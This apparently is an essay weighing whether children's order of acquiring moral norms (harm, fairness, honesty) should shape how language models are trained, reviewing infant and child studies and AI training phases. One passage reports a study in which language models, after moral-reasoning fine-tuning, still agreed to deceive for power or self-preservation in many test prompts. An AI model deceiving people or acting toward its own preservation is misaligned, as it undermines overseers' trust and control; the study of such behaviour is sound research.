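# Whether the order in which children acquire moral norms is evidence about how AI systems should acquire values

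## The question and the background it needs

Some researchers propose that developers should teach AI systems values in the order in which children acquire moral norms. A norm is a standard for conduct that a learner applies to cases, such as "do not hurt others". The most concrete version of the proposal sets the order of a language model's training data. The model would first read simple material about hurting and helping, then material about fair shares, then material about lying and telling the truth, because children seem to acquire these norms in roughly that order. Other versions pick different norms or a different order. All of them treat facts about child development as evidence about how to train a machine, and it is an open question whether those facts can support such conclusions.

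The aim is a model with dependable values. Here, a model's values are the considerations that regularly guide its choices, including in situations unlike its training examples. A model can have values in this sense whether or not it has feelings.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea of bringing up a machine is older than the field of AI. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) suggested writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it, instead of trying to simulate an adult mind. He pictured the child's brain as something like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and guessed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a child. He was writing about intelligence, not morals. He doubted that a teacher could use exactly the same lessons, because the machine would have no legs and other children would make fun of it at school.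 He was unsure whether to teach it chess first or the names of objects in English, and recommended trying both.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012) applied the idea to ethics in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*. They advised those teaching an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability, to fit moral instruction to its stage of development. They argued that lessons on the abstract nature of justice would do little for a system that had not yet learned the practicalities of sharing with its peers, because it would have no experience to connect the lessons to.

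Minai (2025) makes a similar case in *Bounded Alignment*, observing that humans learn values in stages from infancy to adulthood, each matched to what they can currently think and do. In Minai's example, a child who learns to avoid tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult, and an owner has to house-train a dog before its behaviour becomes too complex. Minai would therefore train AI agents in stages of growing complexity, with some value learning in every stage.

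*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version for language models. It proposes rewriting the training text as the experience of a single "I" who reads books, talks with a grandfather and reflects on what happened, and presenting that text in what they call a scaffolded order. To learn about honesty, the model would first read simple definitions, then historical cases of corruption, and finally dilemmas from journalism, medicine and law. Aydin and colleagues offer this as an idea to consider and report no experiment.

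Contributors to online forums about AI safety have made looser suggestions of the same kind, such as "age-appropriate" text sorted by reading level, or children's books before adult ones. They disagree about where to begin. One would introduce harm, care, trust and deception together as a first vocabulary. Another would start with truth-seeking, arguing that every other virtue depends on it, which nearly reverses the harm-first timetable.

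These writers make several different claims about order. Minai uses the tantrum example to argue that values should take hold before the learner becomes powerful. Aydin and colleagues' sequence runs from simple to complex within a single norm, honesty. Goertzel and Pitt come closest to placing one norm before another, but their two norms, sharing and justice, are closely related. None of them proposes the full sequence of harm, then fairness, then honesty. A developer could agree that values should be taught early and that easy cases should come first, and still have no reason to teach norms against harm before honesty.

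Ranking values by importance is also different from ordering them by when they are learned. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) adds to the child-machine tradition a set of values that a program can check mechanically, each with a priority number. In its illustration, protection of life has priority 100, avoidance of serious harm 90 and truthfulness 50, so the program would lie to an attacker rather than reveal where the victim is. Avoiding harm outranks honesty in this scheme, but that doesn't imply anything about which of the two a model should learn first.

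### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. The network is a very large collection of numbers, which training adjusts in phases.

In pretraining, the first and by far the longest phase, the network learns to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) in an enormous body of text from the tokens before it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of openly released models, gives a figure of up to 5.9 trillion tokens for this phase. Developers usually shuffle the text. Aydin and colleagues attribute this to convenience, since random order keeps the software simple, lets many processors work in parallel and helps the statistics converge. A model may therefore process a court judgment, a nursery rhyme and a quarrel about who lied to whom in any order. The text contains plenty of moral content,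 and the model absorbs whatever values it carries, but no one has arranged that content in an order meant for teaching.

Midtraining comes near the end of pretraining or just after it. The model still learns to predict the next token, but developers now select text to build particular abilities. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a model for mathematics and search, describes the phase as "capability-oriented continued pre-training". Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, about a sixtieth as many as its pretraining. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a much larger phase of roughly 1.9 trillion tokens, with a shift toward long documents, reasoning and records of agents carrying out tasks.

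Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers show the model example answers, train it on pairs of answers that people or other models have ranked, or reward it for good results. The proposal's supporters object that much of the deliberate teaching of values happens at this stage. Aydin and colleagues compare it to putting lipstick on a pig, and Minai compares it to civilising an adult raised by wolves.

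Developers already put training data in a coarse order, by phase. The Olmo 3 team calls its choice of data for each stage a curriculum, the usual name for training data in a chosen order. But developers rarely order the moral content. Researchers have tried finer curricula for grammar, since children hear more complex sentences as they grow, but *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that hand-designed orders have not consistently helped.

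Two details of current practice complicate the distinction between "early" and "late" lessons. The first is the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the network's numbers. In most of the K2-Horizon models, it falls during the first stage of midtraining and then stays at a tenth of its peak. A lesson taught after that point changes the network less per step than the same lesson would have earlier. The second is forgetting, the loss of earlier learning when a network trains on something new. The ZGCM-1 team kept including shorter documents while it introduced very long ones, to preserve the model's coverage of ordinary tasks. A developer who taught harm first and then moved on entirely to fairness would risk the model losing some of what it had learned about harm.

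### Three meanings of "order"

The word "order" hides an ambiguity on which much of the argument turns.

The order of emergence is the order in which norms or abilities appear in a learner, regardless of the order in which they are taught. For example, babies hear whole sentences from birth but speak single words first.

The order of presentation is the order in which a teacher or developer supplies the material. A history teacher, for example, may teach the Romans before or after the Vikings.

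Dependence means that learning one thing makes another possible or easier to learn. For example, a pupil who cannot subtract will struggle to learn long division.

Things can develop in a consistent order even if the later ones do not depend on the earlier ones. A baby's lower front teeth usually come through before the molars, but the molars do not depend on them. Similarly, children might condemn hitting before lying because toddlers see a lot of hitting, because parents scold them for it sooner, or because some ability needed to understand lying matures later. Learning about hitting would not have helped the child learn about lying in any of these cases.

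The developmental proposal starts from the order in which moral norms emerge in children, which psychologists observe, and draws a conclusion about the order in which developers should present norms to an AI system, which they control. That conclusion follows only if learning the later norms depends on having learned the earlier ones.

### The argument in four premises

Set out in full, the case for copying the child's order needs four premises:

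1. Children acquire the norms in a regular order.
2. They do so because earlier norms help them learn later ones.
3. The order of training data changes which values a model generalises, that is, applies to cases that differ from its training examples.
4. Models are like children in the respects that make premise 2 true.

If all four hold, a developer has a reason to present the norms in the order children acquire them. If the first fails, there is no order to copy. The second is hard to establish because observing children of different ages shows only the sequence. To show dependence, a researcher would have to find that children who learn the earlier norm sooner or better also learn the later one sooner, and then rule out other explanations, such as attentive parents who teach both.

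Premise 3 concerns only machines, and experiments on them can settle it. But it isn't enough to support the proposal, because order might make a large difference to a model's values even if the best order were a random shuffle or one no child has ever followed. The effect must also survive the rest of training to be useful, and it hasn't survived if two models that learned the same norms in opposite orders behave identically after post-training.

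The oldest dispute is over premise 4. In the 2008 essay *Detached Lever Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that kindly parents succeed with a human baby because evolution has built in machinery that responds to them. He compared upbringing to a lever, and we should not expect a lever to do the same thing when attached to a different machine. Yudkowsky had in mind programs whose responses a programmer would have to write line by line. Language models learn a great many human patterns of response from human text, which weakens the objection somewhat. A narrower form of it still applies, because someone has to show that a model contains whatever in the child makes the early lesson useful for the later one.

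Supporters of the developmental approach concede a good part of this. Minai thinks that present language models differ fundamentally from animals and people, which amounts to admitting that premise 4 is false today, and proposes to make it true by making future agents more brain-like. Goertzel and Pitt trace human empathy to an infant's physical contact with its parents, which a machine lacks, and they recommend giving AI goals quite unlike human ones. They would still use a child's curriculum to teach this very different learner. Drechsler and Plump say outright that the lesson of Turing's paper is not that AI should imitate children literally.

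How much these concessions weaken the argument depends on why learning one norm helps with learning another. Long division includes subtraction as a step, so any learner, human or not, has to be able to subtract. If one moral norm contains another in that way, premise 4 needs almost no further support. Goertzel and Pitt's claim about sharing and justice could be of this type, if the abstract idea is a generalisation from the everyday practice. But if the help comes from something in the child, such as a toddler's distress at another child's crying that later influences its view of cheating, then a model without that distress gets no help from the sequence. The proposals reviewed here do not specify which kind of dependence they assume.

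Even if the argument is sound, an AI system that learned values in the order children do would acquire, at best, the values of a human adult. Goertzel and Pitt point out that people are often not consistently ethical, especially when they hold unchecked power. Minai accepts this limit and holds that nobody should expect more of an AGI agent than of a well-behaved human or a trained animal.

### Three uses of the evidence from children

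The evidence from children can be put to more than one use, and the uses differ greatly in how much they assume.

The most ambitious is as a recipe: train on harm, then fairness, then honesty. That needs all four premises.

A more modest use of the order in children is to predict the order in AI models. Perhaps a model trained on ordinary shuffled text will learn to distinguish harmful from harmless acts before it learns to distinguish fair from unfair ones, as children may do. This use doesn't need premise 3, because nobody is rearranging the training data. It doesn't strictly need premise 2 either. The prediction could come true because harm is simpler to recognise, or because people write about it more often, and the same cause could produce the order in children. The prediction does need a regular order in children and some cause of it that also affects a network trained on text. It is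 also easy to check, since developers can save copies of a model during training and test each one.

The least demanding use of research on children is as a source of hypotheses and test methods. Psychologists have spent decades developing ways to find out what a learner understands but cannot explain, and to distinguish understanding a norm from merely obeying it. Researchers can borrow those methods even if all four premises are false. However, a test designed for people may not measure the same thing in a model.

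*Vertical Moral Growth for Robust Alignment* (Endo, 2026) illustrates the risk. It uses the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning as both a training target and a test. Endo trained several language models, released in 2024 and 2025, on 50 moral dilemmas with answers written to the standard of the sixth stage. The models were not trained on the lower stages first, so the study is not evidence about order. On 20 new dilemmas, every model's average score rose, from between 4.5 and 5.1 to between 5.6 and 6.0. Endo then gave the models 40 prompts that invited them to deceive in pursuit of power or self-preservation. GPT-4o's rate of deception fell from 62.5% to 12.5% in Japanese and from 45% to 22.5% in English. The larger Llama 3 model, which now scored 5.6 on Kohlberg's scale, still went along with the deception 87.5% of the time. The larger Qwen3 model's rate rose from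 22.5% to 37.5%, though with so few prompts the difference could be due to chance. Endo also fine-tuned GPT-4o with a different procedure from the other models, which may explain the contrast between the model families. Even so, the Llama result counts against relying on Kohlberg's scale, because the model scored near the top and still agreed to deceive in most cases.

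## How children come to condemn harm and unfairness

To determine whether children acquire moral norms in a regular order, researchers need an age for each norm, and that age depends heavily on what counts as having the norm. A baby may look longer at one puppet than at another. A three-year-old may object when a puppet breaks something, or tell an interviewer that hitting is wrong. An eight-year-old may give up sweets to avoid ending up with more than the child across the table. These signs can appear years apart for a single norm, so a reported age means little unless readers know which measure was used.

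### Helpers and hinderers

The earliest evidence about harm comes from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007), in which babies of six and ten months watched a wooden shape with eyes try and fail to climb a hill. Sometimes a second shape pushed the climber up from below, and sometimes a third pushed it back down. An experimenter then offered each baby the helper and the hinderer. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. Babies that young have had little moral instruction, so the result suggested that people begin to evaluate how others behave before anyone teaches them to.

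Other laboratories tried to repeat the finding, with mixed results. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2024), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, then made a much larger attempt, with Hamlin on the team. Researchers in 37 labs on five continents used the same hill show and fixed their methods in advance. They tested 1,018 infants between 5.5 and 10.5 months old and included 567 in the analysis. In the social version, 49.34% of infants chose the helper, close to the 50% expected by chance. In a comparison version, the characters pushed an inanimate object, and 55.85% of infants chose the one that pushed it up, which also did not differ reliably from chance. Lucca and colleagues concluded that the preference in the hill show is weaker than the early work suggested, develops later, or does not exist.

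*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (Woo, Tsang and Hamlin, 2026) did find a preference, using a different show. The experiment tested 24 babies at home over video calls. In each episode, a toy bear dropped its ball. One rabbit rolled the ball back in four episodes, and another rabbit ran off with it in four others. Both rabbits then appeared side by side for 30 seconds while a recorded voice asked which one the baby liked. The babies looked at the helper for 10.1 seconds on average and at the hinderer for 6.6, and 22 of the 24 looked longer at the helper.

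The preference nearly disappeared once a rabbit behaved inconsistently. In a second experiment, with 48 babies, one rabbit did the same thing four times and then the opposite once. One planned analysis still found that babies looked longer at the kinder rabbit, but other analyses did not, and only 27 of the 48 babies looked at it more. The babies also did not look reliably longer when the rabbit changed its behaviour, so they may not have noticed the change. In a third experiment, Woo and colleagues put the inconsistent act first, and the babies showed no preference.

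The 2024 and 2026 results can both be right, because the babies differed in age and the experiments used different shows and measures. Woo and colleagues also point to meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies and find an overall preference for helpers even with several failed replications included. But 24 babies tested by one team are weak evidence compared with 567 from 37 labs. Together, the two studies support at most the claim that many babies near their first birthday can tell a consistent helper from a consistent hinderer. The claim that six-month-olds generally prefer helpers now has weak support.

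### What a look or a reach can show

When a group of babies reliably looks longer at one puppet, they must be able to tell the puppets apart, but why they look longer is a matter of interpretation. A long look could reflect surprise, interest, confusion or preference, as McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) point out in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*. Researchers who run helper studies usually interpret a longer look at a character as liking, while those who run the fairness studies described below interpret a longer look at an unequal share as surprise. Each interpretation can be reasonable in its own setting, but only if control conditions exclude the alternatives.

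Reaching is closer to a choice, though a baby who reaches for the helper might just want to play with it. A baby can prefer a helpful companion without thinking that hindering is wrong.

Null results are also hard to interpret. McMillan and colleagues, several of whom worked on the helper replication, could not tell whether its result reflected babies' minds, the particular hill show or some effect of the COVID-19 pandemic. They add that many infant measures have low reliability, meaning that the same baby may respond differently on another day. A large sample can still reveal an average preference, but it does not make each baby's score reliable. Unreliable scores could therefore hide a real connection between favouring helpers in infancy and condemning harm earlier.

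### Hitting, and calling it wrong

Evidence from everyday behaviour depends less on interpreting where infants look. Newborns cry more when they hear another newborn cry, and by their second birthday most children sometimes try to comfort someone in distress. But infants also hit, bite and kick. Around their first birthday they help and hit others more often, and their families respond with strong encouragement or disapproval. Toddlers therefore hit others, and meet with disapproval for it, long before they can state the norm against hitting.

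By their third birthday, many children apply such norms to other people. They often protest when one puppet destroys another's property, even though they have lost nothing themselves. They say that hitting is wrong because it hurts. Interviewers have asked three- and four-year-olds to imagine a place with no rule against hitting, or an adult who allows it. Children this age typically answer that hitting would still be wrong. Psychologists use such questions as one test to distinguish moral norms from conventions.

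The answers about permission count against the simplest account of how children learn this norm. A child who had learned only that adults get cross about hitting should accept it once an adult says it is fine. Parents' corrections may still matter a great deal, for instance by drawing attention to the victim's pain, but children evidently learn more from them than a list of forbidden acts.

Most children in the cultures researchers have studied think unprovoked violence is wrong. They disagree more about special cases, such as using force to defend one's honour or because an authority ordered it. As children grow older, they become more willing to make exceptions to general principles. The three-year-old's judgment about hitting is therefore an early part of the norm against harm, and children learn much of the detail later.

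### From outcomes to intentions

In one of the later developments, children judge an act less by what happened and more by what the person intended. *The development of intent-based moral judgment* (Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues, 2013) reports this shift between the ages of four and eight, in children's judgments of accidents, such as knocking a friend over by mistake, and failed attempts to cause harm, such as aiming a punch and missing.

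Cushman and colleagues asked children separately whether a person was naughty and whether the person deserved punishment. Intention began to matter first in judgements of naughtiness, and the researchers concluded that this change then constrained judgements of punishment. This is evidence that judgements of punishment depend on judgements of naughtiness. However, both judgements concern harm, so the result doesn't show that learning about harm helps a child learn about fairness or honesty.

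When players have something at stake, the shift from outcomes to intentions continues into adolescence. *Reward type influences adults’ rejections of inequality* (McAuliffe, Benjamin and Warneken, 2022) describes two studies that used a bargaining game in which one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Gummerum and Chu tested players aged 8, 12 and 15 as well as adults, and found that older players rejected fewer unfair offers when the proposer had no choice but to be unfair. Sutter found that children aged seven to ten gave more weight to the outcome, relative to the proposer's intentions, than teenagers and adults did.

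Some experiments suggest that infants are already sensitive to intentions, which complicates this picture. *Core Moral Concepts and the Sense of Fairness in Human Infants* (Surian, Parise and Geraci, 2025) reviews one in which ten-month-olds watched a character give a strawberry to one of two recipients. The character then tried and failed to deliver a second strawberry, either to the same recipient or to the other one, so the outcomes were identical. The babies still looked longer when another character approached the distributor who had tried to give both strawberries to one recipient, as if they had expected that character to prefer the fairer distributor. If this interpretation is right, four-year-olds who judge by outcomes may well notice intentions but give them little weight when they say what they think.

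Surian and colleagues also report a rare result from following the same children over time. Infants who passed a test of recognising another person's goal at seven months did better at five years on moral judgements that depended on intention. This fits the idea that understanding other minds helps with moral judgement, but it could also mean that some children are quicker or more attentive at both ages.

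### Infants watching unequal shares

Signs of a sense of fairness also appear early in looking times and much later in behaviour. In Schmidt and Sommerville (2011), *Fairness Expectations and Altruistic Sharing in 15-Month-Old Human Infants*, the main analysis covered 47 babies, who watched films of a person sharing out crackers or milk between two others. A black screen hid the amounts until the end, when the film stopped on the result. In the cracker version, each person had two crackers, or one had three and the other had one. Babies looked at the unequal results for 10.6 seconds on average and at the equal ones for 8.1. When the researchers showed the same food without the people, the times were almost the same (7.1 and 7.4 seconds), so the uneven amounts alone were not enough to hold the babies' attention.

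The same babies then took part in a sharing task. Each chose a favourite from two toys, received both, and met a stranger who asked for one. Of the 38 babies with usable results, 12 gave the favourite, 14 gave the other toy and 12 gave nothing. Of the 12 who gave their favourite, 11 had looked longer at the unequal shares, while 12 of the 14 who gave the other toy had looked longer at the equal shares. Schmidt and Sommerville took this as a sign that concern for fairness and willingness to share develop together. The pattern is striking, but it rests on 26 babies. It also means that the average looking time combines two groups who responded in opposite ways.

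Researchers disagree about how much earlier this sensitivity begins. According to *Fairness informs social decision making in infancy*, Ziv and Sommerville found no expectation of equal shares at six or nine months, while Meristo and colleagues found one at ten. In *Do Infants in the First Year of Life Expect Equal Resource Allocations?*, Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues (2019) found this expectation at nine months, in experiments that tested 120 babies using simple scenes with only two cookies to divide. Surian and colleagues cite positive results from as early as four months. The simplicity of the scenes and the babies' experience may each explain part of the disagreement. In one study that Buyukozer Dawkins and colleagues describe, babies of 12 to 15 months looked longer at unequal shares if they had an older sibling, but not if they had no siblings.

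Babies also seem to adjust their expectations to the individual. In the first experiment of *Infants make moral character inferences in multi-agent social interactions* (2026), infants saw a character act as an aggressor, protector, bystander or victim, or move about at random. How long they then looked at that character's fair and unfair sharing depended on its role. Averaged over all the roles, the difference in looking time between fair and unfair sharing fell just short of statistical significance.

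A baby could predict that people will share equally without thinking that anyone *ought* to. *Cross-cultural differences in early expectations about third party resource distribution* (Meristo and Zeidler, 2022) gives some reason to take that possibility seriously. The researchers showed 54 infants aged 12 to 20 months a cartoon in which a circle with a face delivered two strawberries to two triangles. Each infant saw either an equal or an unequal ending. The 16 Swedish infants looked longer at the unequal one. The 21 infants from the Samburu, a Kenyan herding people with a strict hierarchy of age and sex, looked longer at the equal one. The 17 infants from the Kikuyu, a larger Kenyan group with weaker hierarchies, showed no difference.

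Meristo and Zeidler suggest that babies learn to expect the kind of sharing they see at home. The researchers tested small groups, and they caution that babies sometimes look longer at an *expected* event when a task is difficult. If other researchers confirm the result, though, looking times will be better evidence of what babies are used to than of a norm they hold.

### Refusing less and refusing more

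From about four years old, children can play games in which they have to give something up to be fair. Psychologists call the willingness to do so inequity aversion. McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues (2013), in *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children*, studied it in Boston parks with children aged four to nine. Two children who didn't know each other sat on either side of a machine with two trays, and an experimenter put sweets on each tray. One child made all the decisions, pulling a green handle to tip the sweets into both children's bowls or a red one to drop them all into a middle bowl that neither child could keep.

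Children deciding whether to accept a split of sweets began to refuse one for themselves and four for their partner at about age four, but didn't begin to refuse four for themselves and one for their partner until about age eight. Refusing the second split meant giving up four sweets, rather than one, to avoid getting more than their partner.

McAuliffe and colleagues tested whether children refused unequal splits because of the other child. In their first experiment, with 124 pairs, the experimenter chose some splits deliberately and drew others at random from cards. Children refused unequal splits equally often in both cases, so they were probably not trying to get the experimenter to do better next time. In a second experiment, some children played without a partner. They still often refused one sweet when the other tray held four, although nobody would have received the four. Children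 refused more often when a partner would have received them. They refused the larger share almost only when another child was present.

A four-year-old who turns down the smaller share may do so partly out of disappointment and partly to keep someone else from getting ahead. Either motive could lead a child to refuse without a norm of fairness. Refusing the larger share is better evidence of such a norm because it goes against the child's self-interest.

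The age at which children refuse to take more than their share also depends on the task. In *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023) tested 120 Finnish children aged four to eight, with 24 in each year group. The experimenter gave two erasers to each participant and two to an imaginary child, then asked whether to give the participant a fifth eraser or throw it away. Among four-year-olds, 58% took it, compared with 4% of eight-year-olds, and most five-year-olds preferred to throw it away. When two spare erasers could go equally to two other children, 79% of participants chose to hand them out, so the refusals did not simply reflect a liking for throwing things away.

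The Finnish five-year-olds gave up one low-value eraser, and the other child lost nothing. In the Boston game, the decider gave up four sweets and the partner lost one. That difference may explain much of the gap between ages five and eight, though Finnish norms of equality could also contribute. Antfolk and colleagues also suggest caution because some children didn't realise they would get to keep the erasers, and some said they would have taken more if nobody had been watching.

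Adults also do not always refuse a larger share than their partner's. McAuliffe, Benjamin and Warneken tested 104 pairs of adults in Massachusetts with the machine. The adults refused both smaller and larger shares when the rewards were sweets, but only smaller shares when the rewards were tokens worth money.

### The same game in seven societies

Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015), in *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, tested 866 pairs of children on the same game in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. The deciders were aged 4 to 15. The sites ranged from Boston and Dakar to a Maya community of about 500 people in Mexico. Each pair played 16 rounds, and in half of them each child was offered one treat. In the other half, some pairs were always offered one treat for the decider and four for the partner, and the rest were always offered the reverse.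 Blake and colleagues counted a group as averse to inequality only if its children refused unequal splits more often than equal ones, so that a child who liked pulling the red handle would not distort the result.

Children in all seven societies came to refuse the smaller share, but at different ages. Children in the United States and Canada did so by ages four to six, while those in Mexico did not until about ten. The tendency grew stronger with age everywhere except Mexico. Many of the Mexican pairs already knew each other, and Blake and colleagues suggest that children in such a close community may feel less competitive or more generous towards their peers.

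Children came to refuse the larger share in only three of the seven societies: the United States, Canada and Uganda. In each, this happened several years after they came to refuse the smaller share. In India, Mexico, Peru and Senegal, it did not happen at any age tested. The value of the treats does not seem to explain this, because the pattern was the same for more and less valuable ones.

Blake and colleagues offer several possible explanations. Western parents tend to encourage independence, which might make children care earlier about their reputation among peers. Societies where people often trade with strangers tend to have stronger norms of equal division, and children there may absorb them. The Ugandan children attended schools that had frequent contact with Western teachers and researchers, but Blake and colleagues could not tell whether this contact had influenced the children.

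This is mixed evidence for a regular order. Wherever both refusals appeared, they appeared in the same sequence, but in four of the seven societies the second had not appeared by the oldest ages tested. Children there may adopt it later, or adults may express fairness in some other way. The study also included no communities of foragers or herders, and one village or city cannot represent a whole country.

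### Knowing the norm and following it

Children in Boston can say what a fair share would be long before they turn down a larger share. In *I Should but I Won't*, Smith, Blake and Harris (2013) compared what children at a museum there said they should share with what they shared. The researchers gave four scented stickers to each of 102 children aged three to eight. Some children could put any number in an envelope for another child, while others only said how many they *should* give. In a second study, 59 more children predicted how many they *would* give.

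| Age | Average number they said they should give | Average number they predicted they would give | Average number they gave | Children who gave less than they said another child should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1.76 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 70% |
| 5–6 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 1.15 | 58% |
| 7–8 | 2.00 | 2.09 | 1.71 | 24% |

Children of every age said that they and others should give about half, but only the seven- and eight-year-olds came close to doing so. The samples were modest, with only 11 of the youngest children in the group that could actually share, but the difference between what children said and what they did was large.

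Smith and colleagues tested several explanations for why young children keep most of their stickers. The children said that they themselves should share equally, which suggests they didn't think the norm bound only other people. Three- and four-year-olds guessed that another child had given them an average of 2.82 stickers out of four, so they didn't seem to expect others to be selfish. The younger children also correctly predicted that they would keep most of the stickers, which counts against the idea that they meant to share but then didn't. Scores on two tests of self-control, one of which involved saying "night" to a picture of the sun, didn't explain why older children gave more.

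The reasons children gave did change with age. After sharing, 20% of the youngest children whose answers could be classified mentioned fairness or kindness, compared with 81% of the oldest. The rest talked about what they wanted. Smith and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds know the norm but give it little weight when following it means giving up something they want, and that children give it more weight over the next few years.

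The age at which these children acquired fairness therefore depends on what counts as acquiring a norm. They endorsed fairness by three or four, but it didn't guide choices that required giving something up until they were seven or eight. Acting on a norm in such choices is closer to what a developer wants from an AI system than endorsing it is. Endo's Llama model showed a similar gap between moral reasoning and conduct, whatever its cause.

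The evidence about reasons is weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. In a statistical analysis, the kind of reason a child gave accounted for the whole link between age and sharing, which fits the idea that thinking about fairness makes children share. But the experimenter asked for reasons only after the child had decided, so a child who had just given away two of four stickers could say it was fair even if they hadn't thought about fairness beforehand.

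## How children come to value honesty

Honesty is harder to detect than fairness, because a child can tell the truth without valuing honesty. A two-year-old who admits to taking a biscuit may just not have thought of denying it. Researchers therefore need to establish separately the ages at which children can lie, can tell a lie from a mistake, judge that lies are wrong, and tell the truth when it is against their interest. Children can lie, and say that lying is bad, years before they reliably admit to what they have done.

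### The peeking game

Much of the evidence on children's lies comes from the temptation-resistance procedure. An experimenter puts a toy behind a child's back, tells the child not to look, and leaves the room while a hidden camera runs. The experimenter then returns and asks, "Did you peek?" Most children have peeked, and those who deny it count as liars.

Lewis (2015), in *Origins of Lying*, reviews the first of these experiments, which his team published in 1989. Of 33 children between two and a half and three, only four went the full five minutes without peeking. Among those who peeked, 38% admitted it, 38% denied it and 24% gave no answer. Lewis counts the silent children as deceivers too, which seems too broad, since a child that young may be shy or may not have understood the question. In a later study of more than 180 children aged three to six, 35% of the six-year-olds didn't peek,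 and the rest all peeked and denied it.

In *Children's Conceptual Knowledge of Lying and Its Relation to Their Actual Behaviors*, Talwar, Lee and colleagues (2002) found a similar rise in lying with age in Canada. They promised 123 children aged three to seven a prize for naming a toy from its sound, then played a tune unrelated to the toy, so peeking was the only reliable way to win. About 82% peeked. Nine of the 24 three-year-olds who peeked lied about it, compared with 66 of the 77 older children. When Talwar and Lee tested 150 children aged three to eight for a 2008 paper, 82% peeked and 64% lied, according to a summary on the parenting site The Artful Parent.

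Angela Evans and Kang Lee tried the game on 65 two- and three-year-olds. Jarrett (2013) reported in *Lying is common at age two, becomes the norm by three* that 80% peeked. About a quarter of the two-year-olds lied, compared with 90% of the children older than 43 months.

Children start lying before they can do it convincingly. In one study described by the science news site PsyPost, researchers asked children who had lied a follow-up question, and 74% gave themselves away. The share fell from around 80% at ages three and four to around 50% at ages six and seven.

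These percentages cover only children who peeked, because the others had nothing to hide. Peeking is also a trivial offence, so the game can't show how often children lie about things that matter to someone else.

### First lies and wishful answers

A lie is a statement that the speaker knows to be false and makes in order to deceive. A toddler who has peeked at something and says "no" when asked about it may not be lying. Ahern, Lyon and Quas (2011) point out in *Young Children's Emerging Ability to Make False Statements* that toddlers first use "no" to express what they want, and only later to deny a fact. The toddler's "no" could then mean something like "I wish I hadn't peeked".

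Ahern and colleagues studied when children become able to knowingly say something false. They taught 158 children aged two to five a game in which the children won a coin for claiming to have a bird while looking at a picture of a fish. The game tests only one part of lying, because it involves no deception. Children under about three and a half did no better than chance when the experimenter asked "Do you have a bird?" or "Do you have a fish?" They did even worse on "What do you have?", which required them to produce the false word themselves. Performance improved sharply at around three years and seven months. Only one child younger than that got every question right, compared with half of the oldest group.

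*Peeking and lying in the temptation resistance paradigm in 2.5-year-olds* (Białecka-Pikul, Białek and colleagues, 2022) gives another reason to doubt the earliest lies. The researchers played a version of the peeking game with 252 Polish children aged two and a half. Only 35% peeked, far fewer than in other studies, perhaps because the children had to lift a box or look through a slot instead of turning round. This left a large group of children who had not peeked, which earlier studies had mostly lacked.

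Among the toddlers who answered yes or no, 65 of the 125 who had not peeked said that they had, as did 25 of the 37 who had peeked. Their answers therefore revealed little about what they had done. Białecka-Pikul and colleagues suspect that toddlers tend to agree with adults' questions, and that their denials are mostly impulsive too. They classed 27% of the peekers as liars, but half of those children had said nothing at first and then answered "I don't know" when asked what was in the box.

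Parents report deception much earlier. *The early deception survey (EDS)* (Hoicka, Prouten and Matthews, 2026) collected reports from 130 parents, who described 16 kinds of deception in children under four, the earliest at eight months. But deception is broader than lying, and a parent can easily mistake a baby's accidentally misleading action for a deliberate one. The laboratory work suggests that most children start lying knowingly later, somewhere between three and four.

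### Teaching truthful children about other minds

To lie on purpose, a child has to understand that another person can believe something untrue. This is part of theory of mind, the ability to understand what others believe, want and intend. Children with better theory of mind lie somewhat more. Lee and Imuta (2021), in *Lying and Theory of Mind*, pooled 81 studies of 7,826 children and found a correlation of 0.23, so differences in theory of mind account for about 5% of the variation in lying.

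Neither a correlation like that nor the order in which the two abilities appear can show that one produces the other. Both abilities might improve because children's language or memory is improving.

Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, avoided the problem by changing one of the abilities. The Association for Psychological Science's *Understanding Others' Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie* describes the design. Children aged about three hid a sweet under one of two cups while the experimenter's eyes were closed. The experimenter then asked where it was and looked under whichever cup the child pointed to, so a child could keep the sweet only by pointing to the empty cup. The researchers selected 42 children who told the truth in all ten rounds and so lost every sweet.

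They assigned these children at random to two kinds of lesson, with six sessions over about two weeks. One group learned about other people's minds. In a typical exercise, a child guessed that a pencil box held pencils, found something else inside, and then had to work out what someone who hadn't looked would expect. The other group did exercises about quantities and physical objects. When the children played the hiding game again, those who had learned about minds lied more than the others, and they still did a month later.

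Children were randomly assigned to their lessons, so the two groups should have been alike on average in language, memory and upbringing. Both groups also aged by the same amount and had the same number of sessions with an adult. The content of the lessons therefore probably caused the difference, though with only 42 children the size of the effect is uncertain.

It is less clear which part of the lessons mattered. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function* (Zhao, Shang and colleagues, 2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart. Children who understood at an earlier test that people want and know different things lied more at later ones. Self-control also predicted later lying, but understanding false beliefs, the point of the pencil-box exercise, did not.

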